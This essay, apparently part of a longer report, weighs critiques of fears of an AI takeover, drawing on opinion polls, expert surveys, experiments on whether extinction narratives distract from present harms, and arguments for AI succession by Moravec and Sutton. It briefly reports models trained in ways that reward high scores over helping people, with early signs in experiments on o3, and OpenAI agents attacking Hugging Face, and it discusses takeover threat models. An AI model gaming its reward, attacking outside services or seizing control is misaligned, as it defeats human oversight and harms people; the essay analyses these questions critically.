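Kate Crawford's criticism of the fear of an AI apex predator was partly about who held it. Crawford opened the 2016 New York Times op-ed by naming Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, whose warnings had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. The loudest voices in the debate over superintelligence, Crawford wrote, were affluent white men. For people already facing marginalisation or bias, according to a passage reproduced by Boing Boing, "the threats are here". Crawford's examples of present harm included software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones.

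The criticism claims both that people fear an apex predator because of their own position in society and that this fear distracts from harms AI already causes. Either claim could be true without the other, since a fear confined to a few billionaires might distract nobody, and a fear that everybody shared could distract a whole country.

### Who is afraid of AI

Many people who are neither rich nor influential now fear AI. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

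General unease about AI is even more common. In February, 40% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one (Pew Research Center, 2026). In June, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. A Fox News poll (2026) found that women without a college degree were among the most negative groups. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that 30% of men in Britain but only 18% of women consider AI positive for humanity.

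Most of these figures are weak evidence about fear of an apex predator, since a woman who dislikes AI may be thinking of her job. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares surveys about extinction, and the results go against Crawford's claim. In 2023, 70% of American voters in one poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey. The surveys differ too much to show that privilege makes people less afraid, but they give no sign that only the privileged are afraid.

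However, Crawford was writing about who dominated the debate, and people's circumstances seem to affect which harms they notice. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and found that 8% of the women named bias as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of the men. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point about wealthy countries. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions whether they should come first when misinformation has already done harm in places such as Kenya.

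The strongest version of Crawford's first claim is that a billionaire has little to fear from the police, an employer or a landlord, and may rank a speculative danger first because so few other dangers affect him. That would explain his ranking, but it would not show that the danger is small.

### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire and imagining a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists tested the structure regardless of how he had thought of it. Some dismissals of AI risk commit this fallacy. *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post article in which critics complained that warnings about AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Even if the people giving the warnings behaved like a sect, that would not make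 their claims about how training works any less true.

The origin of a belief matters when people have to take someone's word for it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will come to dominate humans, and an expert then predicts that they will. If the expert would make this prediction 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the listener should raise the estimate to 50%. If the expert would make it 80% of the time in either case, perhaps because it attracts funding, the listener should stay at 20%. This bias makes the prediction useless as evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence for the opposite view.

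Who makes a claim therefore matters less for the six premises, which anyone can examine, than for estimates of the overall risk, which depend heavily on personal judgement. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked 59 people at a meeting on existential risk for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible seldom go to such meetings. One commenter also objected that the organisers chose guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, although the organisers thought this effect was smaller than the commenter did.

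Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun dismissed the danger while working for Meta, which was spending heavily on AI. Researchers who study bias in existing systems need the public to consider bias important, just as safety researchers need people to worry about losing control of AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those in industry averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. These groups were small (18 and 10 people), and the gap doesn't show that a job changes anyone's mind, since people may choose safety work because they were already worried.

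Companies that sell AI have reasons both to dismiss its dangers and to warn of them. Dismissing the dangers helps them avoid regulation, while warning of them makes their products sound powerful and may bring rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Their statements are therefore weak evidence about the risk either way. A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which is good evidence that he believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

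### Whether the fear distracts from present harms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation;
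- it helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate on AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the real harms of today's AI.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives were already influential, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down risks. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. That year, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

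They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. They cite an analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose. But they accept that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

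The test for bias applies to this paper too, since one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. Its examples are also selective. California's laws on deepfakes show that fear of extinction did not stop legislators from acting on present harms, but they might have done more without that fear.

Experiments can make that comparison, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the risks. The table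 gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk on the average rating.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

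After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The −0.42 is the exception that would worry Crawford, and it narrowly missed significance. If the effect was real, reading about extinction made immediate harms seem less serious, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

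Jain's poll suggests something similar about voters. Fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction likely named AI as one of their two most important issues, so the fear is unlikely to have displaced many of their other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

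However, five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and the participants didn't have to divide a budget or a working day, as institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, and notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave questions about funding and regulation open. A regulator's time is limited, so some competition for it seems unavoidable. It is harder to tell whether the causes compete for donations, because someone who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have bought malaria nets instead of funding work on biased software.

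### What AI researchers expect

Few AI researchers name a machine takeover as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for the "one thing" that worried them most, and 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, 4% about alignment and control, and 1% about human disempowerment. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. But they collected the answers in the summer of 2024, and only about 5% of the nearly 100,000 people they contacted completed the survey.

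This result is compatible with an older survey that seems to disagree with it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treated researchers as if they could foresee the future, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk.

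In a more recent study, researchers in Queensland and at MIT consulted 272 experts on AI risk over three rounds. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical precautions, only five remained above 10%. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so these figures don't estimate the chance that machines will dominate humans. The experts' top priorities included cyberattacks and weapons.

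Some prominent researchers are much more alarmed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, which is close to this report's definition of dominance. AI systems would "call the shots" as humans do now, and a person would be as unable to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has some influence over one of the companies he is worried about.

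In *'Sock puppets'*, Shivaune Field (2026) reports that Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Field also reports that Christiano's main concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people. The experiments on o3 found early signs of this problem.

Sceptics reject different parts of the argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which amounts to rejecting premise 4. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises the forecasts in *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on the old sequence of an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. The paper appeared in November 2025, before METR reported faster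 progress at Anthropic and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither event proves the sequence will happen, but a sceptic writing now would have to account for both.

### Which premises divide the two sides

Severin Field's survey found that experts tend to fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and expects people to be able to switch it off. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation, and considers it more like a species than a tool. Of all the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety theory. This might mean that people stop being sceptical once they understand the arguments, or that people who find a subject unconvincing don't read about it.

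Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the claims that divide the two sides. They used AI models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then compared arguments from opposite sides to find root disagreements, which do not depend on another disagreement. The second column of figures shows the results expected if people disagreed about each kind of claim in proportion to how often it came up.

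| What the two sides disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest were about definitions. The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to appear along the way, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and argues that people would get no second chance after a failure. They differ mainly about how fast AI will improve (premise 2) and whether people could recover from a mistake (premise 6).

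More generally, optimists on the podcast argued that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because engineers design it, while pessimists expected goals and abilities to emerge that nobody had planned. The two sides disagree about premises 3 and 5, and experiments such as those on reward-seeking can help resolve this. But people may not change their minds quickly. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months. That project also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts, yet the experts' views hardly converged.

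One podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts. AI models classified the arguments, though human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. Crawford's dispute with people like Bostrom may also depend more on values, because it is about whose problems should come first.

### People who would welcome a successor

A few people accept much of the apex predator argument and welcome its conclusion. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to displace humans and regarded them as humanity's descendants. He later wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

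Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument for succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No single authority runs the world or can decide what everyone does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans enhanced by it. His argument doesn't require machines to despise or attack anyone. The fourth step is the weakest, for the reasons Katja Grace gives against treating intelligence as the only source of power. The other steps also can't support the word "inevitably", since even without a single world authority, governments have sometimes agreed to limit a technology.

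Someone can accept the forecast without welcoming the outcome. Moravec's comparison of machines to children has some force, because most parents accept that later generations will run the world by values they might not share. But parents usually expect their children to keep some of their values and to let them live out their own lives. A machine with values that nobody intended might do neither. One respondent to the survey of safety leaders made a similar distinction, between humans losing control with few of their values preserved and humans deliberately empowering "a successor species that retains many of our values". Whether succession would be a disaster therefore depends partly on premise 3, and perhaps on whether the machines could feel anything.

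Moravec can choose to give way to machines himself, but he can't make that choice for billions of people who have never heard of him.

Moravec and Sutton are useful for judging whether the forecast reflects bias, because they reached much of it through hope instead of fear. But both have spent their careers trying to build intelligent machines, so they have good reason to want that work to succeed and turn out well.
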